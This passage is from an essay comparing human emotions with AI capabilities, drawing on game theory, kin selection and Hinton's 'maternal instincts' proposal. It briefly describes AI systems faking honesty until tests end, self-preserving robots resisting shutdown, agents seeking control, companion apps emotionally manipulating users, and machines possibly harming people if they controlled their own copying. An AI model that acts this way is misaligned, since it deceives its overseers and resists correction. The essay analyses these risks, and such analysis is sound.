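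From the first stage on, most of the students given the detailed questions knew that one of the best decks was best. Their answers showed this more reliably than their choices did. Nearly everyone who chose well could give figures that justified the choice. Of the two clear exceptions, one seemed to be choosing at random, and the other explained in words what her figures did not show. Maia and McClelland noticed that the supposedly bad decks pay best at the start, because their losses come later. They therefore judged each choice by what that player had seen so far.

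In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that Maia and McClelland's study had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. They welcomed its finding that players knew the right strategy better than they followed it. In their view, emotion helps turn knowledge into action, whether or not the process is conscious. Maia and McClelland had a simpler explanation, that some players were still exploring the decks or enjoyed taking risks.

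The patients' failure is harder to explain away, but it may have little to do with gut feelings. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks showed their losses early, and patients with similar damage then played about as well as healthy people. The patients seem to have had trouble giving up decks that had looked good at first. Dunn and Lawrence point out in a critical review that evidence for the hypothesis comes largely from this one task.

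The experiments therefore give reasonable evidence that damage to this part of the brain harms decisions, and weak evidence that decisions are guided by unconscious bodily signals. Neither result shows that a machine needs emotion. A short program that tried every deck several times and kept track of the average result from each would soon settle on the good ones.

### Guilt and anger as commitments

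The economist Robert Frank makes a case for emotion that would hold even if feelings never improved anyone's judgement. In his theory, emotions are commitment devices: they bind people to acts they would otherwise have reason to avoid. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells two of his examples. In one, two friends want to open a restaurant, where one will cook and the other will keep the accounts. Each could easily cheat the other, so if both acted only on calculation, they might never open it. In the other, a neighbour lets cattle stray into a farmer's wheat. The neighbour knows that a calculating farmer would put up with the damage, because a lawsuit would cost more than the wheat is worth.

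Guilt makes someone a safe partner, because they would feel terrible about cheating. Anger deters others, so people keep their cattle off the land of a farmer who is known to lose his temper. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) gives blushing as another example. A blush may expose a lie at an awkward moment, but being known as a person who blushes can be very useful.

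Acting on these emotions usually puts a person at some disadvantage. Friedman and Singh (2008) observe that if revenge only reduced a person's fitness, less vengeful people should have replaced vengeful ones long ago. Revenge can persist if other people expect it and behave better as a result. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* extends this explanation from honesty to the more hostile side of human nature, and notes that commitment can evolve between strangers who meet only once.

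In Frank's model, people work in pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 4, and if both cheat, each earns 2. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheat earns 6 and the cooperator earns nothing. Cooperators show signs of their honesty, such as blushing when they lie, but reading these signs takes effort, which reduces earnings by 1. A cooperator who checks for the signs always finds another cooperator, and so earns 4 − 1 = 3. If *h* is the share of cooperators in the population, a cooperator who trusts a random partner earns 4*h* on average.

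| Share of cooperators | Trusting unchecked pays | Checking pays | What cooperators do | Cheats earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3 | Check | 2 |
| 75% | 3 | 3 | Either | Between 2 and 5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 3 | Trust | 5.6 |

Checking is worthwhile when cooperators are scarce, and it leaves cheats to pair with one another and earn only 2, so cooperators gain share. Once cooperators are common, they stop checking, and the cheats do very well and gain share. The population settles at 75% cooperators, where 4*h* equals 3.

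The share of cooperators depends on the cost of checking, *c*. Trusting and checking earn the same when 4*h* = 4 − *c*, where *h* is the cooperators' share, so cooperators settle at 1 − *c*/4 of the population. When *c* is 0.4, they make up 90%. When *c* is above 2, cooperators earn less by checking than cheats earn from one another, and the cooperators die out. When *c* is 0, the cheats disappear, as they would if every cheat were born with a letter D on the forehead, an illustration from Frank, in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*.

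### When the signs can be faked

If cheats could blush as convincingly as anyone without reducing their own payoff, cooperators could no longer detect them by checking. Checking would only reduce a cooperator's payoff from 4*h* to 4*h* − 1, so nobody would check. A cheat would then earn 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*), or 4*h* + 2. That is 2 more than a cooperator earns, whatever the mix, so cooperators would die out and everyone would end up with 2.

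Biologists call this the green-beard problem, a name from Richard Dawkins. A gene could spread if it gave its bearers a green beard and made them kind to others with green beards. But a mutant with the beard and no kindness would receive help without giving any. A defender of Frank can answer that guilt produces both the honesty and the blush, so a mutant without guilt would lose the blush too. This is a good answer as long as nothing else can produce a blush.

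In *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), the economist Jason Collins questions whether trustworthiness is hard to fake, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may be rare because people find them out and stop dealing with them. In that case, reputation would explain much of the honesty that Frank attributes to emotion, and a calculating person who cared about the future would also behave honestly.

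Some evidence suggests that people can predict whether others will cooperate. In a 1993 experiment by Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, strangers talked for half an hour and then each chose in private whether to cooperate or cheat. They predicted one another's choices better than chance, even though they all knew about the game beforehand and so had a reason to deceive. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) repeated the main parts of this design three times, and the finding held when they combined their results with all other known replications.

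Checking partners may not be worth the effort even when it works better than chance. Suppose people in Frank's population accept 90% of the cooperators they check and 60% of the cheats. The share of cooperators among the partners they accept rises from 75% to 82%, which adds only about 0.27 to the average payoff. Checking reduces the payoff by 1, so nobody would do it. In real life people get much of this information without extra effort, because they talk to a new partner anyway, but the advantage is still much smaller than in a model where checking never fails.

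Some game theorists reject the model itself. In a game like this, played once, cheating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so if guilt stops someone from cheating, their payoffs are different and they are playing another game. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, ask what would be left of Frank's theory without its game theory. Binmore (2006), who follows Thomas Hobbes in tracing most cooperation to rational self-interest, complains that the idea of reliable facial signals keeps returning after he thought critics had discredited it. The objection about payoffs weakens Frank's account of rational choice more than his account of evolution, because guilt can change what a person wants without changing the food or money that affects their fitness.

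### How anger works on a machine

Frank's argument doesn't require both sides to have emotions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second refuses, both get nothing. A purely calculating second player would accept $1, but in experiments many people refuse offers below about $2 or $3.

A machine offering a person a share of $10 would earn more if it took into account that people angrily refuse low offers. Suppose people refuse an offer of $2 half the time and an offer of $4 only 5% of the time. The machine would earn an average of $4 by offering $2 and $5.70 by offering $4. It would offer people twice as much because it expected their anger, even if it felt nothing itself and outperformed them at every task.

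The threat to refuse a low offer, like a strike, works only while machines need something that people can withhold. A machine that could predict people's responses very well could also offer them only the least they would accept.

### Machines with needs of their own

If emotions give humans an advantage over machines, it may disappear once engineers build machines with something that serves the same functions. In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots that have to keep themselves in good condition. Animals do this through homeostasis, the regulation of internal conditions such as temperature and blood sugar, and Damasio thinks feelings grew out of it. They suggested using soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot would register damage to its body and have a reason to avoid it. They thought a robot with something at stake would cope better with unfamiliar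 conditions, and that linking its feelings to those of others could make it sociable.

A simple rule gives a machine something like hunger. Suppose its battery is at *b* percent and its need for charge is (100 − *b*)². The machine's reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces this need. Charging from 20% to 30% reduces the need from 6,400 to 4,900, a reward of 1,500. Charging from 80% to 90% gives a reward of only 300. Because the same amount of charge brings five times the reward when the battery is low, the machine will drop other work to recharge. Engineers could add similar terms for heat or damage, and the machine would then prioritize its largest need.

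Giving machines needs, such as self-preservation, would provide some of the functions of emotion, but it could also make them more dangerous competitors. A robot that protects itself has a reason to resist being switched off, which most owners would not want. Owners can also get much of the benefit without giving a robot any needs, for instance by programming a delivery robot to return to its charger when its battery falls to 20%.

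### Promises that others can read

Machines may also be able to make promises without emotion. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how in 2004 with program equilibrium. Each player in a game submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. With Frank's payoffs, two copies of this program earn 4 each. Anyone who submits a different program gets at most 2 against it, so neither player gains by changing. The two cooperate even in a single encounter, without guilt, reputation or a court to enforce the deal.

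The rule is very brittle, because two programs that follow it will fail to cooperate if one has an extra space in its code. FairBot, a later program described by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2014, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that this proof exists when both programs are FairBots, so they cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever, even if different people wrote them in different ways.

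Today's AI systems are much harder to read, and nobody can yet prove from a language model's weights that it will keep a promise. A partner would also need to know that the code it was shown is the code that is running. Machines are easier to test than people, because one copy behaves much like another. A buyer could tempt one copy to cheat in ten thousand ways before hiring the rest, which nobody could do with a human bookkeeper. But a system that recognised the tests could fake honesty by behaving well until they were over.

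If engineers solved these problems, checking a machine could become extremely easy. If each check reduced a machine's payoff by only 0.04, Frank's formula would give 99% cooperators, compared with 75% for people who lose 1 by checking. Machines could then trust one another more than people do.

Frank's numbers can also be used to estimate roughly whether emotion can make up for lower capability. Human cooperators earn 3 once the population mix is stable. Suppose machines are *k* times as productive, so their payoffs are all *k* times as large. If they have no way to commit themselves, they cheat one another and earn 2*k*, so people stay ahead as long as machines are less than one and a half times as productive. But if machines can check one another with almost no loss of payoff, they earn nearly 4*k* and could match people while being almost a quarter less productive. The exact figures mean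 little outside this example, but they show that trust can offset a moderate disadvantage and that it helps whichever side can establish it more easily.

### Imitation without feeling

Machines can also show signs of emotion without feeling it. A language model can apologise, sympathise and sound hurt, and when it has a synthetic voice or face, people respond much as they would to a person. Heylighen reports that this fluency has led a growing number of observers to suspect that chatbots are conscious, and that even Dawkins now seems convinced that one of them is.

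A person's blush can be evidence of honesty because guilt can cause both. This answer to the green-beard problem fails for machines, because a model can learn to write a convincing apology from millions of human ones, regardless of how it behaves afterward. People therefore judge easily faked signals with instincts that evolved when faking was hard.

*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an arms race between reading other people and manipulating them, which may end in a standoff if both abilities improve at the same rate. Humans and machines improve at very different rates. Developers release several versions of a model in the time a child takes to learn to recognize lying. People can respond by relying less on how someone comes across and more on records, contracts and independent tests, as banks do when deciding whom to lend to.

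### Function and experience

A robot that pulls its hand away from a flame may feel nothing. Philosophers distinguish what an emotion does from what it is like to have it, and natural selection can act only on what the emotion does. If one animal avoids fire because it hurts, and another behaves in exactly the same way without feeling anything, both leave the same number of offspring, so selection favors neither.

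Feeling may still have evolved because of what it does. If the pain itself makes an animal protect a wound, selection will favour animals that feel pain. But an engineer might produce the same behaviour in a machine in another way. Heylighen argues that language models cannot feel or suffer because they have no vulnerable body to maintain. If he is right, robots like those of Man and Damasio might be closer to having feelings than language models are. Whether machines can suffer matters a great deal for how people should treat them, but a machine does not need feelings to win a contract or take over a field.

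### What emotions cost

People can exploit a reaction they can predict. In extra time of the 2006 World Cup final, the Italian defender Marco Materazzi insulted the sister of the French captain, Zinedine Zidane. Zidane headbutted him and was sent off, and France lost on penalties. The same temper might have deterred insults in a neighbourhood where he had to live for years.

Criminals exploit fear and trust by cloning a relative's voice from a short recording, then phoning a grandparent to ask for bail money. The caller invents an emergency because frightened people are less likely to check the story. A machine could do this to millions of people at once and learn from every call which words worked. Machines can also be deceived, and people have often talked language models into ignoring their instructions. But developers can respond by updating every copy of a model, and they have no comparable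 way to change how people react to fear.

Emotions can also fail without anyone exploiting them, because they evolved for conditions that have since changed. Many people fear snakes, which kill about five Americans a year, but few fear cars, which kill nearly 40,000. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year.

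Fear and anger respond best to sudden danger from a visible attacker, such as a predator or a thief. They would probably serve people well against robots that attacked a city. A steady rise in the price of land, or a population that shrank a little in each generation, would provoke much less of either emotion, and people would have to notice those changes by measuring them.

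## Attachment and cooperation between unequal parties

Anger and guilt help sustain cooperation between people who can harm or reward one another. A newborn baby can do neither, yet adults lose sleep for months to keep it alive because of attachment, a lasting emotional bond to a particular individual that motivates closeness and care. If machines ever held most of the power, people could be in a position like the baby's, and their survival would depend on whether the machines cared about them or gained something by helping them.

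### Attachment and shared child-rearing

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory from the 1950s onwards. He thought attachment was an adaptation in its own right, while many psychologists at the time thought babies love their mothers because mothers supply milk. Among early hunter-gatherers, a toddler who wandered off alone could be killed by a leopard, so natural selection favoured children who cried, clung and followed when a familiar adult moved away. In 1958, the American psychologist Harry Harlow found evidence against the milk theory. His infant monkeys spent most of the day clinging to a dummy covered in soft cloth, even when a bare wire dummy held the bottle.

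Human babies usually become attached to several people. Among other living apes, mothers do almost all the childcare, but *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* reports that in human societies, people other than the mother provide about half of it after early infancy. The American anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy calls this cooperative breeding. She thinks apes whose children grow so slowly and need so much food and care could not have evolved without helpers. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* reports that such helpers occur in only 9% of bird species and perhaps 3% of mammals, and that among primates only humans and a family of small monkeys, the marmosets and tamarins, rely on them for a large share of the food.

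Sharing also protected families from bad luck. *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family* describes field studies of South American hunter-gatherers in which a husband and wife could not find enough food for their children by themselves. An Ache hunter in Paraguay might bring home little meat for three months because of illness, injury or chance, and his children ate what others had caught. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* traces this dependence back about two million years, to early humans on dry savannas where food varied greatly with the seasons. Human parents clearly do get help, but *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* notes that some researchers dispute the label "cooperative breeding" because breeding systems with helpers differ so much between species.

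Hrdy also concludes that selection favoured human babies who were good at engaging other people. An infant ape can count on its mother, but a human infant had to win over aunts, grandmothers and older children too. If she is right, people easily form bonds outside the family because their ancestors needed to. This may also explain why they bond with dogs and chatbots.

### Relationships and length of life

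Relationships also seem to affect how long adults live. *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010) combined 148 studies of 308,849 people in total. Participants were 64 years old on average at the start, and researchers followed them for an average of seven and a half years. People with stronger relationships had 50% higher odds of surviving.

Readers who mistake odds for probabilities will overestimate the difference. About 29% of participants died during the studies. If 67% of people with weak relationships survived and 75% of people with strong ones did, the odds of survival would be about two to one and three to one, a 50% difference.

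The result also depended on how researchers measured relationships. The odds were 91% higher for people who scored well on detailed measures of their involvement with family, friends and groups. The odds were 19% higher for people who lived with someone, and that increase could be due to chance.

Sick people may lose touch with their friends, so poor health could explain part of the link between relationships and survival. Researchers can't test this by randomly assigning people to be lonely. But Holt-Lunstad and colleagues found about the same effect among people who were healthy at the start as among patients. A later meta-analysis left out people with severe or terminal illness. *Public health nurses for case finding, assessment and referral* reports that it covered 70 studies and linked social isolation to a 29% higher risk of death and loneliness to a 26% higher risk. Relationships therefore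 probably help people live longer.

All these studies compare humans with other humans. They show that people do worse without relationships, but not that relationships give people an advantage over machines. A server runs just as well without company, so in a contest with machines the human need for it could be a weakness, like the need for sleep. Any advantage would come from what attached people do for each other, such as raising children or nursing the sick.

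### Kinship

Natural selection can favour helping others even without affection. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives five mechanisms for this and a condition for each. In all of them, *c* is the fitness the helper loses and *b* is the fitness the recipient gains.

For relatives, the condition is Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton:

*rb* > *c*

Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the gene behind the helping. Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, give a common formula for it:

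*r* = (*Q* − *Q̄*)/(1 − *Q̄*)

Here *Q* is the probability that helper and recipient carry identical copies of the gene, and *Q̄* is the same probability for two random members of the population. In a large population *Q̄* is close to zero, so *r* is about 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. If sharing food takes one unit of fitness from the helper and gives three to the recipient, selection favours sharing with a sibling (3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which is more than 1) but not with a cousin (3 × 1/8 = 0.375, which is less).

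Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards. He writes that kin selection happens only when the ratio of cost to benefit is greater than relatedness (*r*), which would make people more generous to strangers than to their own children. His conclusion about humans still holds under the correct rule. A person does not carry copies of whatever makes a machine helpful, so *r* is zero, and no benefit is large enough to satisfy the rule.

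Hendrycks also says that people are more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we would not like AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. The comparison mixes up two meanings of relatedness. People share a lot of DNA with cows, but they share it with all other people too, so helping a cow does not make any human gene more common than its rivals. In Hamilton's sense, cows and AI systems are equally unrelated to people. Kinship does not explain why people treat cows badly and dogs well.

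His expectation that kinship will make AI systems favour one another over people is only partly right. If half of all AI systems were copies of one model and half were copies of a rival model that had nothing in common with it, two random systems would match half the time, so *Q̄* would be 0.5. Copies of the same model would have a relatedness of 1, while copies of different models would have a relatedness of (0 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or −1. Kin selection would then favour helping copies of one's own model and perhaps harming copies of the rival, but it would not unite the two models against people. If every system were a copy of one model, selection would have no variation to act on. The copies might still cooperate because they had the same goals, but that would not be kin selection.

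A relatedness of zero gives a machine no reason to help people and, by itself, no reason to harm them. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* explains that selection favours spite, or harm that also hurts the attacker, only when the victims are less similar to the attacker than those who benefit. In Krupp and Maciejewski's example, the attacker's neighbours have an 80% probability of sharing the relevant gene and the victim has no chance of sharing it. Relatedness to the victim is then −4, and selection can favour an attack that harms the attacker up to four times as much as the victim. If the probability is 20%, the limit falls to a quarter of the harm to the victim.

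A data centre full of copies of one AI system would resemble a neighbourhood of close relatives. If harming people freed electricity for those copies, then by Hamilton's logic, selection could favour the harm, and Hendrycks would be right about a bias against humans. This requires machines that control their own copying. As long as people control it, a system that harms them will probably end up with fewer copies.

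### Reciprocity

Unrelated animals can also cooperate by returning favours. Suppose two partners help each other every time they meet, and after each meeting there is a probability *w* that they will meet again. They meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average, so each gains (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). A partner who takes help and gives none gains *b* once, and then the other stops helping. Cooperating is therefore better when

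*w* > *c*/*b*

For a machine dealing with people, *c* is what the machine loses by helping and *b* is what it gains from human help. The last column of this table uses a strategy Nowak describes, in which a partner has probability 1 − *c*/*b* of forgiving a failure to help, so that one mistake does not start a long round of retaliation.

| Value of human help, if helping people costs 1 | Chance of meeting again must exceed | Average number of meetings at that point | Failures forgiven |
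|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 11 | 9% |
| 1 or less | No chance is high enough | – | – |

As human help loses value, cooperation requires a longer relationship and leaves less room for mistakes. Hendrycks expects human help to lose value once AI systems are far more capable than people. He observes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them.

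In parts of Africa, people cooperate with a wild bird, the greater honeyguide, which leads them to bees' nests. The people drive off the bees with smoke and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax. The honeyguide is no cleverer than a raven, but it knows where the nests are. People could likewise remain useful to machines if they still had something that machines could not easily get elsewhere. Where people can buy sugar, however, fewer of them follow the birds.

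Hendrycks pays more attention to *b*, the benefit a machine gets from human help, than to *c*, what it gives up by helping in return. A very productive machine might gain little from people but also give up very little by helping them. If human help were worth 0.1 to it and it gave up 0.02 by helping, the chance of meeting again would only have to exceed 0.2 for cooperation to be worthwhile. A machine could easily come to give up that little by providing medical advice, but it would give up more by providing food if growing it took land that machines would otherwise use for solar panels.

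Reciprocity also weakens when both sides know when it will end. If both knew the date on which machines would become self-sufficient, the machines would have no reason to help people in the last exchange before it. People would expect this and have no reason to help in that exchange either, so neither side would have a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the present. Cooperation rarely breaks down this completely in real relationships, partly because nobody knows the end date. People would therefore be safer if the date were uncertain than if both sides believed a published forecast.

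### Reputation, groups and moral reasoning

A good reputation can earn help from third parties if the probability of knowing someone's reputation exceeds *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the helper gives up and *b* is what the recipient gains. Machines could keep much better records than human gossip does, but the records would protect people only if those reading them cared how machines treated people. Customers, for example, do not distrust a butcher for killing pigs. At present the customers of AI companies are human, so mistreating humans damages a system's reputation. If AI systems came to deal mostly with one another, they might care only about how their partners treated AI systems. A system that expects a stronger successor could still have a reason to care about people, because it would benefit from a norm that the strong protect the weak.

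Selection among groups favours cooperation if groups of cooperators grow and split faster than groups of cheats. *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) models groups that can split in two when they reach a certain size. Nowak gives the condition for cooperation as *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, where *b* is the benefit of help, *c* is its cost, *n* is the maximum size of a group and *m* is the number of groups. Help has to be worth more than 1.5 times its cost with 20 groups of up to 10 members, and more than 21 times its cost with five groups of up to 100. Countries and large companies are few and big, so this effect would be weak among them. Hendrycks adds that groups of humans and machines would lose to groups of machines alone unless the humans contributed something. He also points out that competition between groups can make them vicious to outsiders, as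 it does among chimpanzees.

Machines might become more moral as they become more intelligent, as many people think humanity has done by extending its concern from the tribe to foreigners and animals. Hendrycks says that relying on this would mean accepting three claims, all of which he doubts: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that a machine that knows them will act on them. For example, a machine that concluded it should maximise total pleasure might replace people with AI systems that needed less space and energy to be happy.

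### Dogs and wolves

Dogs are the best evidence that a weaker population can benefit greatly from a stronger one's affection. They descend from an extinct population of wolves and would usually lose a fight with a living wolf, but they outnumber grey wolves by at least 2,800 to one. There are probably between 700 million and a billion dogs, and about 250,000 grey wolves.

Affection explains only part of this. People have also killed wolves across much of their range, and most of the world's dogs are strays or village dogs that live largely on scraps and rubbish. Still, people tolerate and feed dogs far more than they do any other large predator.

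Dogs may have gained this position partly through a response that evolved for babies. In 2015 Miho Nagasawa and her colleagues studied oxytocin, a hormone involved in the bond between mothers and infants. They measured it in the urine of 30 dogs and their owners before and after each pair spent half an hour together. Oxytocin rose most in the pairs where the dog gazed longest at its owner. Hand-raised wolves seldom looked their owners in the eye, and the researchers found no such effect with them. In a second experiment, they sprayed oxytocin into dogs' noses. Female dogs then gazed at their owners for longer, and the owners' own oxytocin rose, but male dogs did not respond this way. The samples were small and urine is an indirect measure of what happens in the brain, so the idea that gazing and oxytocin reinforce each other needs more evidence, but dogs' habit of looking people in the face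 is well established.

Affection also helped sustain the horse population after tractors replaced working horses and their numbers collapsed. The United States now has more than six million horses, about twice as many as the horses and mules it had in 1960, but only a quarter of the population's former size. Few of them do farm work. People keep them mostly because they enjoy riding and like horses.

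### Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that intelligent machines be given "maternal instincts" toward people. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton expects intelligent agents to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He thinks people should give such agents these instincts instead of trying to dominate them. He said a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

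Hinton also expects most of these machines to keep the instinct even if they could remove it, because they would not want people to die. This follows from the theory of instrumental convergence, since a system that cares about people would see that it would protect them less if it stopped caring. The tendency to preserve one's goals would therefore make a caring machine more reliable, although it makes a badly designed one dangerous.

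Critics of the comparison with mothers include the philosopher Paul Thagard, cited by TechCentral.ie, who argues that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, so a machine could only simulate caring. Simulated care would keep a person alive just as well if it were dependable. The more serious worry is that it might stop when the machine's incentives changed. Human care is also conditional. Hrdy has documented many societies in which mothers with too little food or help abandoned newborns. She sees this as part of how maternal care evolved, since a mother who could not raise every child did better by saving her strength for those likely to live.

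Machines also lack kinship with people. Natural selection favors a mother's care because her child carries half of her genes. A machine would gain no such advantage from caring for people, so under ecosystem selection that care would tend to disappear. Even a 1% disadvantage per generation could nearly eliminate caring machines within a few years if a new generation appeared every day. Hinton's plan therefore works only if people keep control of copying, or if caring machines prevent less caring ones from spreading.

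Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the proposal a simplified version of his own. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that LeCun wants to build AI systems that can act only to achieve the goals people give them, within fixed guardrails. These would include empathy and obedience to humans, along with simple rules such as not waving a kitchen knife near people. But obedience and empathy can conflict, as when a toddler wants to play in the road and his mother stops him because she cares about him.

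The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected at the same conference that AI should preserve people's dignity and their power to make their own decisions. Her objection applies even if the plan works perfectly, because good mothers often overrule their children. Children eventually grow up and leave, but people would permanently remain the less capable party.

In November 2025 an interviewer asked Hinton whether work on the idea had begun, and he answered "Not really," according to Csaba Balogh, whose paper *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes a small start. Balogh argues that a machine has to learn care as a child before it can act as a mother. In his simulated world, people ask for water, and a "child" network can bring it or earn a reward by carrying on with its own task. Each request has a deadline, and the water is sometimes poisoned. A "mother" network blocks harmful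 actions and trains the child to score every action by how little harm to others the child can still guarantee afterwards. An action that need not lead to any harm scores 1, one that leaves somebody thirsty scores 0.2, and poisoning scores 0. After the mother has left, a veto limits the child to actions that score at least 0.5, or to the best available action if none do.

Balogh uses a veto because a large enough reward can outweigh any ordinary preference for helping. If helping had a score of 1 and a reward of 3, while ignoring a request had a score of 0.2 and a reward of 100, a child that multiplied score by reward would ignore the request, since 20 is more than 3. The veto prevents the child from choosing that option, however large the reward. In a second simulated world, where the child had to avoid hurting people with words, none of the protected networks' 270 conversations was harmful.

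These results hold only for situations that Balogh defined in advance, and only if the machine cannot tamper with the veto. Hinton was counting on the machine choosing to keep the veto, but Balogh has no general result on whether it would. A rule that overrides whatever the machine wants is also closer to LeCun's guardrails than to a mother's attachment. Balogh also found, incidentally, that testing can miss errors. When he trained the mother mainly on the child's usual behaviour, her errors seemed negligible, but they were between 13% and 27% when he checked every possible situation and action.

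### Humans as pets

People who depended on the affection of more capable machines would be rather like pets. Butler predicted something similar in 1863. According to Boudry, who disagrees, Noah Smith has recently suggested that people may end up as AI's pets instead of domesticating it. The facts support Boudry for now, because people decide which AI systems get copied and machines have no such control over human reproduction.

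Müller, Steels and Szathmáry question who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating ingredient. Boudry finds this misleading, like claiming that poodle genes manipulate our liking for cute animals when people simply selected poodles for their fluffiness. The choice between these descriptions makes no practical difference for poodles, because a poodle cannot study its owner's tastes and redesign itself. An AI system might be able to do both, and then it would matter a great deal whether people were choosing its traits or it was exploiting their preferences.

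Pets are a success in purely Darwinian terms, but their owners decide how many there are and what they are like. Most bulldogs are now born by caesarean section because breeders have selected for such large heads. Affection can also give way when owners expect hard times. In the first week of the Second World War, Londoners, many of whom presumably loved their animals, had about 400,000 cats and dogs put down, according to the historian Hilda Kean. The government had not ordered it, and no bombs had fallen on the city.

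### Attachment to machines

For now, machines depend on human goodwill rather than the reverse, and some already benefit from human attachment. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or a partner. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers.

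OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after a six-month reprieve, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Thousands of people signed petitions to keep it. By then several families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. Users' attachment had kept the model running longer than OpenAI intended, but OpenAI still made the final decision, as an owner does with a dog.

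Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company existed. One reason was that some users value particular models. In early 2026 it also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying customers after officially retiring it. People's attachment to a machine can therefore help protect it, even if the machine has no feelings.

People also benefit from these relationships. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues reported in 2025 that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. But companies can also profit from attachment. In another study, De Freitas's team examined 1,200 goodbyes that users had sent to popular companion apps. In roughly four out of ten cases, the app answered with an emotional appeal, such as a message meant to make the user feel guilty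 for leaving. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye.

The effects of long use are less clear. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people in 2025. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people and depended more on the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation topics, but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

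Misdirected care can reduce the number of young a bird raises. A cuckoo chick hatches in a reed warbler's nest, pushes out the warbler's eggs and calls like a whole brood of hungry chicks. The warblers feed it until it is several times their own size, and raise none of their own young from that nest. A companion AI would have a comparable effect on human numbers only if people gave it time and affection that would otherwise go to partners and children. A four-week trial is much too short to show whether people do this.

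## Long timescales: merger, continued selection or an end to selection

Some species that lived in close association have merged into a single organism, while others, such as the reed warbler and the cuckoo, have remained separate. If humans and machines merged, neither would displace the other. Selection could also continue until both had changed beyond recognition, or someone could stop it.

### How two microbes became one cell

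In what biologists call a transition in individuality, formerly separate reproducers become parts of one reproducing unit. The best-known case is the origin of the complex cells that make up all animals, plants and fungi. Roughly two billion years ago, a bacterium came to live inside an archaeon, another kind of microbe. Its descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy. The original bacterium probably had thousands of genes, but a human mitochondrion has 37. Many of the other genes moved to the cell's nucleus, and a mitochondrion can no longer live or reproduce outside a cell.

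In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues that people could enter a similar union with AI. He thinks this is much more likely than people merging with one another into something like a beehive. Unlike hives, human societies do not leave daughter societies that resemble them.

A person and an AI system would become one evolutionary unit only if such pairs met Lewontin's conditions. According to *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, human–AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and transmit their organisation. A person might think and act as one with a brain implant, but if their children were born without it, the pair would not have reproduced as a unit. Conversely, Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*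 that a human–AI pair with some properties of an evolutionary individual would need further organisation to be a single mind.

When unlike partners unite, the hard part is ensuring they are inherited together. Rainey reports an experiment with two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers grew 60 mixed communities in small wells, where an equal mixture of the strains looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 communities furthest from yellow and started two new communities from each of the others. After 35 rounds the communities were still yellow. When the researchers instead chose communities at random, the green cells, which grew slightly faster, took over every well.

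The green cells spared the red ones only because of the researchers' rule, under which green cells that crowded out their neighbours were discarded along with them. Rainey calls an outside arrangement of this kind a scaffold. In models he cites, the partners then evolve interactions that keep the mixture balanced even after the scaffold is gone.

### Inheriting a parent's AI

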